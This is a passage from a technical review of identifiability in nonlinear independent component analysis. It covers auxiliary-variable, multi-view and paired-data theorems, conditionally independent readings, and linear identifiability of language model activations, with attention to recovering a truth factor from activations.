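2. The noise is independent of the factors and has a known distribution, whose characteristic function is nonzero almost everywhere.
3. The statistics are differentiable almost everywhere, and the k statistics of each factor are linearly independent on every set of positive measure.
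4. There are nk + 1 values of u, written u₀, …, uₙₖ, for which the nk × nk matrix L with columns λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(uₙₖ) − λ(u₀) is invertible.

In the last premise, λ(u) is the list of all nk parameters. Suppose a second model of the same kind, with factors s̃ and statistics T̃, gives the same distribution of x for every u. Then an invertible matrix A and a constant vector c exist such that

T(s) = A T̃(s̃) + c.

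Two further theorems give sufficient conditions for A to only reorder the factors, so that each learned factor depends on a single true factor. The first applies when k is at least 2, and requires the statistics to be twice differentiable and f to have all its second-order cross derivatives. The second applies when k is 1, and requires the statistics not to be monotonic and f to have continuous partial derivatives.

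Khemakhem and colleagues consider the exponential-family premise mild because such families can approximate any distribution. But better approximations generally need more statistics per factor (k), and a larger k requires more values of u. With 100 factors, the theorem requires 101 values of u if k is 1 and 501 if k is 5.

### How subtraction removes the Jacobian

The proof first removes the noise. Adding independent noise multiplies the characteristic function of the noiseless data by that of the noise. Both models have the same noise, so we can divide out its characteristic function, and their noiseless distributions must also be equal.

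The log density of the noiseless data is

log p(x | u) = Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ(sᵢ)λᵢⱼ(u) + Σᵢ log Qᵢ(sᵢ) − Σᵢ log Zᵢ(u) + log V(x),

where V(x) is the volume correction that comes from the Jacobian of f⁻¹. The second model has a similar formula with its own V, and the two formulas must agree for every u. Now take the equation for u₁ and subtract the equation for u₀. Neither V nor the baselines depend on u, so they disappear from both sides:

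Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ(sᵢ)[λᵢⱼ(u₁) − λᵢⱼ(u₀)] = Σᵢⱼ T̃ᵢⱼ(s̃ᵢ)[λ̃ᵢⱼ(u₁) − λ̃ᵢⱼ(u₀)] + a constant.

With a single distribution of data, a false solution can use its Jacobian to make up for having the wrong factors. After the subtraction it can't. Repeating the step for u₂, …, uₙₖ gives nk linear equations for the nk statistics of the true factors, and because L is invertible, we can solve them. The solution is the formula with A and c. (If u is continuous, one can differentiate with respect to u instead of subtracting.)

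An example shows how the factors then separate. With two zero-mean Gaussian factors whose variances change, the formula becomes

s₁² = a s̃₁² + b s̃₂² + c.

The left side reaches its minimum wherever s₁ is 0, which is a curve in the plane of the learned factors. If a and b were both positive, the right side would reach its minimum at only one point, and if either were negative, it would have no minimum. So one of them must be zero, and s₁² depends on only one learned factor. Since the map between s and s̃ is continuous and one-to-one, s₁ equals that learned factor up to sign and scale. Time-contrastive learning doesn't require its features to be invertible, which is why it can return the square alone.

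### The rank condition for two Gaussian factors

For a zero-mean Gaussian with variance σ², the log density contains the term −s²/(2σ²), so λ = −1/(2σ²). With two factors and k = 1, the theorem needs three values of u. The table shows two sets of three segments.

| Variances of (s₁, s₂) in the three segments | Columns of L | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (4, 1), (1, 4) | (3/8, 0) and (0, 3/8) | 9/64 |
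| (1, 1), (4, 4), (9, 9) | (3/8, 3/8) and (4/9, 4/9) | 0 |

The variances (1, 1), (4, 1), (1, 4) pass because each factor's variance changes while the other's stays the same, whereas (1, 1), (4, 4), (9, 9) fail because the two variances always change together. In all three failing segments, the factors form a round Gaussian cloud, which is preserved by any rotation and by the swirl described earlier, whose angle depends on the radius. The data therefore can't rule out even a strongly nonlinear entanglement of the factors, and adding more segments where both factors have equal variance wouldn't help.

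The condition concerns differences in λ, but it is easy to test differences in variance by mistake, which can give the wrong answer. For the variances (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 5), the differences in λ are (1/4, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/5), which aren't proportional, so the condition holds. The differences in variance are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which are proportional and wrongly suggest that the condition fails. Khemakhem and colleagues put the variances themselves into the matrix in their illustration, where the factors have variances u and u². Their conclusion still holds, because the λ's also satisfy the condition for any three different positive values of u.

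The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The segments (1, 1) and (4, 1) alone provide too few values of u for the theorem, but subtracting their log densities still isolates s₁². Once s₁ is known, the other factor must be Gaussian and independent of it, and the only smooth, one-to-one functions of s₂ that qualify are s₂ and −s₂. This last argument would fail if there were a third factor whose distribution also stayed the same across segments, because a smooth, one-to-one function could mix s₂ and s₃ without changing their joint distribution. An auxiliary variable that affects only one factor can therefore make that factor recoverable while leaving the rest entangled.

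### Gaussian factors whose means shift

Suppose instead that both variances stay at 1 while the means in three segments are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The parameter λ is now the mean, so L has columns (2, 0) and (0, 2) and is invertible. But the statistic is s itself, which is monotonic, so the theorem that separates the factors doesn't apply.

Under these assumptions, nothing else can separate the factors. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two independent Gaussians with variance 1 and means (0, 0), (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, 1.41), which fit the data equally well. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the linear indeterminacy always remains when only the means of Gaussian factors change. The auxiliary variable therefore makes it possible to undo only the nonlinear part of the mixing.

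Linear ICA could find the axes in this example if there were a fourth segment with means (2, 2), all four segments were equally common, and the factors were independent in the pooled data. This would work because each pooled factor would be an even mixture of two Gaussians, which isn't Gaussian.

### Discrete factors and discrete observations

The theorem assumes that the factors vary continuously. Its proof differentiates the statistics with respect to the factors, which is impossible for a truth factor that is either +1 or −1. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether such a factor is identifiable, though the earlier argument about separate clusters may settle some cases. Every function of a ±1 variable is a linear function of it, so the only statistic available is s itself. This is the monotonic case, so even if the theorem extended to discrete factors, it would still leave a linear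 map undetermined.

The published version of the 2020 paper also claimed identifiability for discrete observations, such as binary variables, generated by continuous factors. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. A continuous range of factor values can't map one-to-one onto a finite set of outputs, so f can't be injective. The researchers expect to need a different kind of proof, but their simulation with 100 discrete observed variables and ten continuous factors suggests that recovery is possible. For a language model, this gap affects theories about tokens, which are discrete. Activations are real-valued vectors, apart from rounding, so the obstacle there is a discrete truth factor.

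### Simulations

In the identifiable VAE, unlike an ordinary one, the prior over the factors depends on u, through a network that computes λ(u). The encoder also receives u. To test the model, Khemakhem and colleagues generated five zero-mean Gaussian factors in 40 segments of 1,000 points each. They drew the variances at random between 0.5 and 3, mixed the factors with a four-layer neural network, and added a little noise. The theorem requires only six suitable segments for this problem.

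The identifiable VAE reached a mean correlation of more than 95% with the true factors. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed to recover them. The score can't be the small-sample artefact that Joshi and colleagues warned about, because there were 40,000 data points for five coordinates. But the three baselines didn't receive the segment labels, so the comparison mainly shows how much those labels help.

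Time-contrastive learning did almost as well on similar data, but Khemakhem and colleagues found a case where it fails. They made the mean of one factor jump between segments and set one observed variable equal to that factor, while the other observed variable was a nonlinear mixture of both factors. The classifier could then recognise the segment from the unmixed variable alone, so it did far better than chance without separating the factors. The identifiable VAE still recovered them, because it has to fit the whole distribution of x. High classification accuracy is therefore poor evidence of recovery. This is consistent with the theory, because a perfect classifier would still need the exact log densities.

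Real data rarely come with known factors. Khemakhem and colleagues applied their method to scans of six brain regions in one man over 84 successive days, using the day as the auxiliary variable u, and used the recovered factors to infer which regions influence which. Two of the inferred links were anatomically impossible as direct connections, but both could reflect indirect influence. Time-contrastive learning gave impossible links that indirect influence could not explain.

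### How much data recovery needs

All the theorems so far assume infinite data. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Lyu and Fu, 2022) derives a bound for generalised contrastive learning with N samples. It bounds the average squared size of the cross derivatives ∂²sᵢ/∂yⱼ∂yₖ, where the true factors s are functions of the learned coordinates y. These derivatives are zero when recovery is perfect, but they would also be zero for a leftover linear mixture such as y₁ + y₂. The equations in the proof appear to bound the products of first derivatives as well, which would limit linear mixing too.

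For a fixed network, the bound shrinks at best like N^(−1/4), where N is the number of data points, so halving it takes at least 16 times as much data. More data can't reduce the part of the bound that measures how far the best available network falls short of the ideal classifier. Larger networks reduce that part but are harder to fit. In simulations with two factors, five segments and 5,000 or 10,000 data points, recovery improved as Lyu and Fu widened the hidden layers from 4 units to 64, but eventually got worse with wider layers.

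The bound is also inversely proportional to the square of a number that measures how far the variability condition is from failing. The rank condition can nearly fail too. Changing (4, 4) to (4, 4.1) in the failing example makes the determinant nonzero, but only about a hundredth as large as in the passing example. The factors would then be identifiable with infinite data, but in a realistic sample the segments would look almost exactly like those in the failing example.

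Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, gives a more optimistic answer. In this analysis the necessary sample size is proportional to

(d + log(1/δ))/(ε²Δ),

where d is the number of factors, ε is 1 minus the mean correlation, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Δ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the factor distributions for any two values of u. Halving the error would take four times as much data. Jiang's experiments matched the predicted dependence on d and Δ closely, but not the dependence on ε. The error should have fallen like n^(−0.5), and the best result was n^(−0.0014), at which rate a hundredfold increase in data reduces the error by less than 1%. Jiang blames the training procedure rather than the theory.

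Another problem is that Δ measures only whether the distributions differ, not whether the factors change in different ways. If there are three independent Gaussian factors and u changes only the first one's variance, from 1 to 4 to 9, Δ is about 0.13 and the formula gives a finite sample size. But the other two factors can be rotated into each other without changing the distribution of the data, so no sample is large enough to separate them. Neither paper gives a sample size that is reliable for a dataset of a few thousand statements whose activation vectors have thousands of coordinates.

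### When an auxiliary variable is a label in disguise

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner allow u to be a class label. They argue that someone with labelled data may want to understand its structure rather than predict the labels, for example when the classes are experimental conditions. But if u is the factor the analyst hopes to discover, the method still requires labels for it. A researcher who used "true" and "false" as the values of u would be training a probe.

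Less direct cases can amount to nearly the same thing. Suppose 90% of the statements from source A and 50% of those from source B are true, the sources don't differ in any other way, and each supplies half the data. The best classifier for the source then gives a true statement a 64% chance of coming from A and a false statement a 17% chance. Its output depends only on truth, so the source serves as a noisy truth label and the classifier is in effect a truth probe. If the sources also differed in popularity, the output would mix truth and popularity, as in the linear case.

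The theorem's remedy is to use many sources in which truth and popularity change in different ways. The analyst needn't know the share of true statements in any of them, which is an advantage over using labels. But someone has to assemble sources that differ in reliability, and data sets of statements usually exist because somebody checked which statements were true. It is therefore useful to ask whether anyone had to judge the factor in order to record u. Nobody has to when u is the time of a recording, but when u is the name of a curated collection, somebody may have judged every item. The same question arises when topics or prompts are used as auxiliary variables.

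An analyst can't avoid the problem by computing u from the data point itself. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner consider x₁ = s₁ + s₂ with u = x₁. Given u, the first factor equals u − s₂, so the factors are completely dependent, which violates the central premise that they are independent given u. They add that identifying the factors with such a u would contradict Darmois's result. Clustering activations and using the cluster numbers as u would therefore not be enough without a further assumption.

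Neighbouring data points are a better label-free source of information. In *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA*, Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues (2021) object that earlier methods often need to observe something about a hidden process, such as when a signal changes its behaviour. They prove that factors are identifiable, up to order and coordinate-wise reparametrisation, if they are independent of each other and each has sufficiently strong and non-Gaussian dependence over time or space. The result also holds when the noise has an unknown distribution.

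Liu (2025), in *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows*, uses the rest of each factor's sequence as that factor's auxiliary variable. The factors are identifiable if they depend on their own sequences in sufficiently different ways. If two Gaussian factors have the same dependence after rescaling, any rotation of them fits equally well, as in the linear case. Statements in a running text might have usable structure of this kind.

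## Recovery from several views or from pairs

A second observation of the same thing, such as the sound that accompanies an image, can take the place of an auxiliary variable, and neither observation needs a label. Researchers call such observations views if they share some or all of their latent factors. The theorems about views cover three kinds of data, with different premises and conclusions for each.

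| Data | What differs between the observations | What the data can determine |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of the same factors | The noise on each factor, and usually the mixing function | Each factor, blurred by its noise |
| Pairs that share some factors | The factors that aren't shared | Single factors or blocks of factors, depending on which ones change |
| Three readings of one discrete factor | The errors | How accurate each reading is, and how common each value is |

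### Two recordings of the same factors

Gresele and colleagues named their 2019 paper after the Rosetta Stone, which has one decree in three scripts. Champollion could already read the Greek. The paper asks what someone could learn from a stone with only two texts, both in unknown languages. Its model is

x₁ = f₁(v), x₂ = f₂(w),

where v and w are two noisy versions of the same independent factors s. The noise is component-wise, so vᵢ depends only on sᵢ and some noise of its own, and so does wᵢ. The mixing functions f₁ and f₂ can be any smooth, invertible functions, and they can differ from each other.

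The method is again contrastive learning, with the second view as the auxiliary variable. A classifier learns to distinguish matched pairs, in which x₁ and x₂ come from the same s, from mismatched pairs. Its best score, log p(x₁, x₂) − log p(x₁) − log p(x₂), is again a sum with one term per factor. If the views differ enough, a classifier restricted to scores of the form Σψᵢ(h₁ᵢ(x₁), h₂ᵢ(x₂)) can reach the best score only by unmixing both views.

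Suppose, for example, that every factor is −1 or +1 with equal probability and each view adds standard Gaussian noise. The best score is then

Σᵢ log(1 + tanh vᵢ tanh wᵢ).

If there is a single factor and half of all pairs are matched, a pair with readings of 1.5 and 1.0 has a 63% chance of being matched. For readings of 1.5 and −1.0, the chance is 24%.

The noise is essential. Without it, the scrambled factors from the 2019 impossibility theorem would explain both views as well as the true factors do, since we could undo the scrambling inside f₁ and f₂ separately. The classifier would also be useless, because each x₁ would have exactly one possible partner and the classifier could be perfect by memorising the pairs.

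### When two views are distinct enough

Gresele and colleagues call their main assumption Sufficiently Distinct Views. Let D be the number of factors, and let αᵢ be the log density of wᵢ given vᵢ. For any v and w, the first and second derivatives of every αᵢ with respect to vᵢ form a vector of 2D numbers. The assumption is that, for every v, there are 2D values of w whose vectors are linearly independent.

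The proof uses these lists as the coefficients of a system of equations. Let y be the learned coordinates for x₁. Each term of the classifier's score contains only one of them, so differentiating the score by yⱼ and then by a different yₖ gives zero. The true score must satisfy the same equation:

Σᵢ [αᵢ″ (∂vᵢ/∂yⱼ)(∂vᵢ/∂yₖ) + αᵢ′ ∂²vᵢ/∂yⱼ∂yₖ] = 0.

The derivatives of v don't depend on w, but the α's do. With 2D linearly independent lists, the products and cross derivatives must all be zero, so each vᵢ depends on at most one learned coordinate.

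The condition fails when one view is clean and the other adds Gaussian noise to it. If v = s and w is s plus standard Gaussian noise, the second derivative of αᵢ is always −1 and the first is wᵢ − vᵢ. With two factors, every list has the form (−1, −1, w₁ − v₁, w₂ − v₂). Its first two entries are equal, so at most three lists can be linearly independent, and the condition needs four. If the factors are also Gaussian with equal variances, they cannot be identified, because rotating both views by the same angle leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The condition concerns the relation between the views, though, so the factors themselves may be Gaussian, as Gresele and colleagues point out. They give an example that satisfies the condition, in which the spread of wᵢ depends on the size of sᵢ.

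The ±1 factors with Gaussian noise in both views also meet the condition. Here the two derivatives are T − tanh vᵢ and tanh² vᵢ − T², where T = tanh(vᵢ + wᵢ), and they vary independently enough as wᵢ changes. The proof uses only the distributions of v and w, which are smooth even though those of the factors are not, so the argument seems to cover a two-valued truth factor, unlike most of the theorems in the earlier sections. But the remaining premises are demanding, because truth would have to be independent of every other factor, and every factor would have to appear in both views with its own noise.

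### What the recordings determine

If one view has no noise, the method recovers s from it, up to order and coordinate-wise reparametrisation. If both views are noisy, it recovers v and w but not s. In the ±1 example, an analyst would get a distorted version of the reading 1.5, which suggests but doesn't prove that the factor was +1. The two sets of coordinates are aligned, so coordinate 3 in both views belongs to the same factor. As the noise in one view shrinks to zero, the coordinates from that view approach s.

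Averaging many noisy views reduces the noise. If each view adds independent noise of variance 1, the average of 100 views has an error of about 0.1. But the average is meaningful only if the views share a scale, and the method returns each view on its own distorted scale. Gresele and colleagues therefore look for a correction to each view such that the gaps between the corrected views and their average have mean zero, are independent of each other and don't depend on s. They prove that, with infinitely many views and bounded variances, any such corrections remove the distortions, apart from one shift and one scale per factor that all views share. An analyst can't directly check that the gaps don't depend on s, because s is unknown. Gresele and colleagues conjecture that a weaker, checkable condition would be enough.

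A suggested application is brain imaging, where many people respond to the same stimulus and each person's brain mixes and blurs the shared response differently.

### Pairs that share some of their factors

Two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm are a different kind of pair. Some joint angles have changed between the frames and others haven't, and the same camera recorded both. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, study pairs of this kind. One image comes from factors s. The other keeps a random subset of these factors, draws new values for the rest, and uses the same mixing function. The theorem has three premises:

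1. The factors are independent and continuous, and the mixing function is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
2. Exactly k factors change in every pair. The analyst knows k but not which factors change.
3. For each factor, there is a positive probability that two randomly drawn pairs have shared sets with only that factor in common.

Any model that meets these premises and matches the distribution of pairs then recovers the factors, up to order and coordinate-wise reparametrisation.

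Suppose there are three factors (position, size and colour) and k is 1. If any of the three may change, the possible shared sets are {size, colour}, {position, colour} and {position, size}. The first two overlap only in colour, the first and last only in size, and the last two only in position, so all three factors can be separated.

If position is always the factor that changes, the only shared set is {size, colour}. Position is still recoverable, but size and colour stay mixed. In the earlier numerical example, the scrambling map from the impossibility theorem turned (0.9, 0.5) into (0.82, 0.82). An object with size 0.9 and colour 0.5 in both images therefore has scrambled values (0.82, 0.82) in both. The pair still appears to share two factors, so the data provide no evidence against the scrambled model.

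Knowing k rules out models that blend a changed factor with a shared one. For example, if a model blends position with size, a change in position alone alters both blended coordinates, but the analyst knows that only one factor changed.

The overlap premise is stricter than necessary. With four factors and k = 1, each shared set has three members, and any two such sets have at least two members in common, so the premise fails. But an earlier step of the same proof shows that the changed factors and the shared factors form separate blocks. A factor that sometimes changes alone is a block by itself, so all four factors are recoverable if each sometimes changes alone.

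It is hard to change only a statement's truth value. Replacing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Italy" also changes the country. A researcher would need other pairs in which the country changes but the truth value doesn't, such as "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy", though the city changes there too. The theorem would still not apply directly, because it assumes continuous factors.

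### The 15,000-model study

To use pairs in practice, Locatello and colleagues adapted the β-VAE. The encoder processes both images, and the method compares the two results coordinate by coordinate, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a coordinate's divergence is below the midpoint between the largest and the smallest, the method treats that coordinate as shared and replaces both versions with an average. With divergences of 0.1, 0.2 and 5, for example, the midpoint is 2.55, so the first two coordinates count as shared and the third as changed. The user doesn't have to supply k, but at least one factor must stay the same.

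They trained over 15,000 models on five image data sets. About 9,000 were unsupervised baselines, using the same six methods as the 2019 study, and 6,000 learned from pairs. The models trained on pairs were clearly more disentangled than the baselines, even when the number of changed factors varied at random from pair to pair. They were also competitive with the best unsupervised models, which the researchers picked using labels. Models trained on pairs did better when fewer factors changed per pair.

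In the 2019 study, no label-free score consistently identified the good runs. The most useful result here may be that the researchers could choose among models without labels, by how well each one reconstructed the pairs. Models with low reconstruction error also tended to be more accurate on later tasks, including tests where, for example, every training object was red and no test object was.

Some of the methods received extra information about which factor had changed. This generally helped when exactly one had changed. When several had changed but the information covered only one, performance got worse because the method treated the others as shared. A researcher who assumes that two statements differ only in truth risks the same mistake.

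The conditions were favourable because the researchers built the pairs from the known factors of each data set, so every factor changed in some pairs and stayed fixed in others. The factors in these data sets are discrete, so the theorem does not guarantee this success.

### Labels, matches and rankings

Sometimes an analyst knows more about each pair. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, compare three kinds of information about a chosen factor or group of factors:

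- **Restricted labelling** gives the value of the chosen factors for every data point, but not the values of the others.
- **Match pairing** gives pairs that share the chosen factors, without their values. It is easier to collect photographs of different people wearing the same glasses than to define labels for styles of glasses.
- **Rank pairing** shows which of two data points has the larger value of a single factor.

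In their analysis, disentanglement requires two properties, consistency and restrictiveness. Suppose a learned coordinate z₁ is meant to represent the size of an object. It is consistent with size if the size never changes while z₁ stays fixed. It is restricted to size if changing z₁ alone changes only the size.

Shu and colleagues prove that each kind of information guarantees consistency if the learned model matches the distribution of the data together with the extra information. None of them guarantees restrictiveness. For example, suppose size and hue are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, with hue measured around a colour wheel so that 0 and 1 are the same hue. A model could learn z₁ = size and z₂ = hue − size, wrapped around the wheel. These coordinates are also independent and uniform, and z₁ matches every size label. But changing z₁ from 0.2 to 0.5 while z₂ stays at 0.4 also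 changes the hue, from 0.6 to 0.9.

z₁ is good enough for reading the size, but not for editing the size while leaving the rest alone. Similarly, labels could make a truth coordinate reliable for reading truth off the activations without ensuring that changing it changes only truth.

Combining several sources of information can give more than each gives alone. If z₁ and z₂ together are consistent with factors 1 and 2, and z₂ and z₃ together are consistent with factors 2 and 3, then z₂ is consistent with factor 2. Consistency for a group of factors is equivalent to restrictiveness for all the others, and consistency for every single factor gives full disentanglement. These rules hold even if the factors are dependent or discrete, but only if every factor can be computed exactly from the data.

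The intersection rule could isolate truth if a researcher had both paraphrases, which share a truth value and a topic, and pairs that share a truth value and a writing style but not a topic. Truth would be the only factor common to both kinds of pair. To build the second kind, someone would have to know that two statements on unrelated topics have the same truth value. Enough of these matches would sort all the statements into two groups, which amounts to labelling them, except for deciding which group to call "true".

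In experiments on five image data sets, Shu and colleagues' results mostly matched the theory. Models given one kind of pairing for every factor had consistently high disentanglement scores. Shu and colleagues also trained 864 models on Shapes3D with information about consistency or restrictiveness for particular factors. The two properties were strongly correlated, although neither implies the other. Shu and colleagues attribute the correlation to the models' inductive biases, and suggest that it has led other researchers to believe their labels provide guarantees that they don't.

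### Shared content as a block

Many image models learn from pairs made by cropping or recolouring a picture. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) call the factors that never change in such pairs content, and the factors that may change style. They prove that content is block-identifiable, which means that the learned representation ĉ equals h(c), where c is the vector of content factors and h is some invertible function. This representation contains all the information about content and none about style beyond what content implies, but it may mix the content factors in any way.

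The factors can be dependent within and between blocks, so truth could be correlated with popularity. The theorems require continuous factors with a density that is positive almost everywhere, a smooth and invertible mixing function, and a known number of content factors. Every style factor must also have a positive probability of changing, and when a group of style factors changes, all small changes to that group must be possible.

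One of the theorems concerns an encoder g that outputs numbers between 0 and 1, one per content factor. Training minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x and x̃ are the two images and H is entropy, a measure of how widely the outputs spread. The distance term rewards giving both images the same representation. Without the entropy term, an encoder could satisfy it by giving every image the same output.

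The proof reuses the Darmois construction, which was an obstacle to identifiability earlier. Applying it to the content factors gives an encoder whose outputs are uniformly distributed and the same for both images in a pair. Uniform outputs have the highest possible entropy, so the best encoders must also have uniform outputs that match across each pair. If such an encoder depended on style, some small change of style would make its two outputs differ for a set of pairs with positive probability. The encoder can therefore depend only on content, and because its outputs are uniform, it preserves all the information about content.

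von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this with five content factors and five style factors. The table shows how well the learned representation predicted each block, as R².

| Chance that a style factor changes | Dependence within blocks | Style depends on content | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | No | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | No | No | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 75% | Yes | No | 0.98 | 0.37 |
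| 75% | Yes | Yes | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The 0.80 may not indicate a failure, because content partly predicted style in that test. The 0.37 is stronger evidence of one. Content and style were independent there, so some information about style probably leaked into the representation. A representation with too few coordinates contained only a blend of the content, while one with too many also encoded style in the spare coordinates.

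Real augmentations worked less cleanly. The researchers rendered images of seven kinds of object and trained encoders on altered copies. Cropping a picture never changes the kind of object, so that should count as content. But an encoder trained with small crops alone scored 0.14 at identifying the object, about the same as guessing among seven, while the background colour was perfectly predictable. Two crops of a picture usually share a background colour, and the encoder relied on that instead. Colour distortion alone gave a score of 0.42. Crops and colour distortion together gave 1.00, because the background colour no longer matched between copies.

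A researcher could treat paraphrases of a statement as altered copies of it. The shared block would then contain truth, along with the topic, the people mentioned and everything else that paraphrasing preserves. Even a perfect result would leave truth mixed with these, and an imperfect encoder might capture the topic and omit truth, as the image encoder omitted the object.

### Three readings of a two-valued factor

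The theorems so far concern unmixing the data. A much older approach starts with several imperfect readings of the same hidden category. Suppose each statement is true or false, and three such readings each output +1 for "true" or −1 for "false". The readings must be conditionally independent given the truth, meaning that once we know whether a statement is true, knowing whether one reading is wrong doesn't help predict whether the others are.

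Two binary readings are not enough to recover the five unknowns, which are the share of true statements and each reading's accuracy on true statements and on false ones. The readings have four possible combinations, whose frequencies supply only three independent numbers. With three readings, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers.

Counting alone doesn't prove identifiability. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, describe a model with three classes and four binary readings that has 14 unknowns and 15 available numbers, and still isn't identifiable. They rely instead on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. For each reading, write a matrix with one row per class, containing the probabilities of the reading's possible outputs in that class. The Kruskal rank of the matrix is the largest number I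 such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. If there are r classes, all with positive probability, and the three Kruskal ranks satisfy

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

then the data determine all the unknowns, up to the names of the classes.

With two classes, the right side of Kruskal's condition is 6. An informative reading has different rows for true and false statements, so its Kruskal rank is 2, and the ranks of three informative readings sum to exactly 6. If one reading is a coin flip, its two rows are equal, so its rank is 1 and the condition fails.

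The theorem requires the number of classes to be known. If truth and popularity both affect the readings, there are four classes. Allman and colleagues prove that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 binary readings are enough for r classes, for almost all parameter values, so five readings are enough for four classes. But the four classes would be unnamed and, as with the four clusters in the discussion of negation, nothing would show which division corresponds to truth.

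### A worked example

If each reading is equally accurate on true and false statements, and half the statements are true, the solution is a short formula. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use it to combine noisy sources of training labels. Let t be the truth (±1), and let a be the average of a reading multiplied by t, which equals twice its accuracy minus 1. Since t² = 1, the average product of two readings is

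E[r₁r₂] = E[(r₁t)(r₂t)] = a₁a₂,

where the last step uses conditional independence. These products are the correlations between the readings, which we can observe. Three correlations give three equations, and solving them gives

|a₁| = √(ρ₁₂ρ₁₃/ρ₂₃).

If readings A, B and C have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their a's are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The correlations are then 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. The formula gives √(0.48 × 0.32/0.24) = 0.8 for A, which is an accuracy of 0.9. The accuracies of B and C can be recovered in the same way.

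Swapping "true" and "false" throughout would give accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 but the same correlations. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, note that unlabelled data cannot reveal such a swap. We can rule it out by assuming that the readings are better than chance on average.

### When readings share errors

If their errors were independent, B and C would both be wrong on 6% of statements. Suppose they are both wrong on 10% instead, while their accuracies stay the same. Their correlation then rises from 0.24 to 0.40, and the estimates change as follows.

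| Reading | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The formula treats shared errors as shared knowledge, so it underrates A, the only reading with independent errors, and ranks B first. The wrong estimates fit all three correlations exactly, so the analyst can't detect the error from the fit.

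Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021) show in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* that more unlabelled statements don't remove the bias from shared errors, whereas accuracies estimated from labelled data approach the right values as the sample grows. Adding readings can help if, as Chen and colleagues do, we compute each accuracy from every available triplet and take the median. If we add an independent reading D with an accuracy of 0.75, the three triplets that contain A give 0.81, 0.90 and 0.90, so the median is correct. But two of B's three triplets also contain C, and B's median is still wrong at 0.89. With six readings, most of B's triplets would leave C out and the median would be right.

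In a real labelling task, Chen and colleagues got an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 64.8 from unlabelled data, 68.1 with the median and 71.8 from an equal amount of labelled data. The median therefore closed about half the gap between the unlabelled and labelled results.

Steinhardt and Liang suggest another remedy for some shared errors. People write the digit 4 in more than one way, and the style of a particular 4 affects every view of it. The views may be independent once we know both the digit and the style. The method can then recover the finer classes, each a digit in one style, and merge them into digits. But each view must be detailed enough to distinguish all the finer classes, and a single binary reading can distinguish at most two.

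They also extend the method to sequences, where the past, the present and the future can serve as three views of the current hidden state. In the simplest case, with two hidden states and binary observations, Allman and colleagues show that three consecutive observations are generically enough. A text might qualify if the truth or falsity of one sentence affected the next and nothing else connected them, but neighbouring sentences usually share a topic and an author too.

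The correlations determine how closely each reading follows the hidden variable they share, but not whether that variable is truth, even when conditional independence holds exactly. Suppose A, B and C follow popular opinion with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and their errors are independent given what most people believe. The correlations are again 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so the formula returns 0.9 for A. But if popular opinion is right about 90% of the statements, A's accuracy on truth is only 0.82.

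## What is known to be determined in a language model's activations

Perfectly successful training would determine a language model's last-layer activations up to an invertible linear map. A concept that one perfectly trained model represents linearly would then be linearly readable in all such models. Separating the concepts without labels requires further assumptions, and researchers have tried sparsity, non-Gaussianity and filtered data sets.

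### What accurate prediction determines

In its final step, a language model compares its last activation vector f(x), computed from the context x, with a stored vector g(y) for each token y:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Diederik Kingma prove in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two such models give the same probabilities for every context, then f′(x) = A f(x) for a single invertible matrix A. The main premise is a diversity condition. If the activations have M coordinates, there must be M pairs of tokens (a, b) whose difference vectors g(a) − g(b) are linearly independent in both models.

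The proof uses the log ratio of the probabilities of a and b, which is (g(a) − g(b))·f(x) because the sum in the denominator cancels. Both models must give the same ratio, so M pairs give M linear equations, and the diversity condition lets us solve them for f′ in terms of f.

Suppose two language models each have two activation coordinates and the same three tokens. The first model stores the token vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second stores (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). When the first model's activation is (1, 2), the log odds of the second and third tokens against the first are 1 and 2. The second model gives the same log odds when its activation is (1.5, −0.5), which is half the sum and half the difference of the first model's coordinates. If the first model's coordinates were truth and popularity, each of the second model's coordinates would mix the two, and the models would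 still predict equally well. We cannot tell from the predictions which coordinates are right, because we can apply any invertible matrix to the activations f and cancel its effect by changing the token vectors g.

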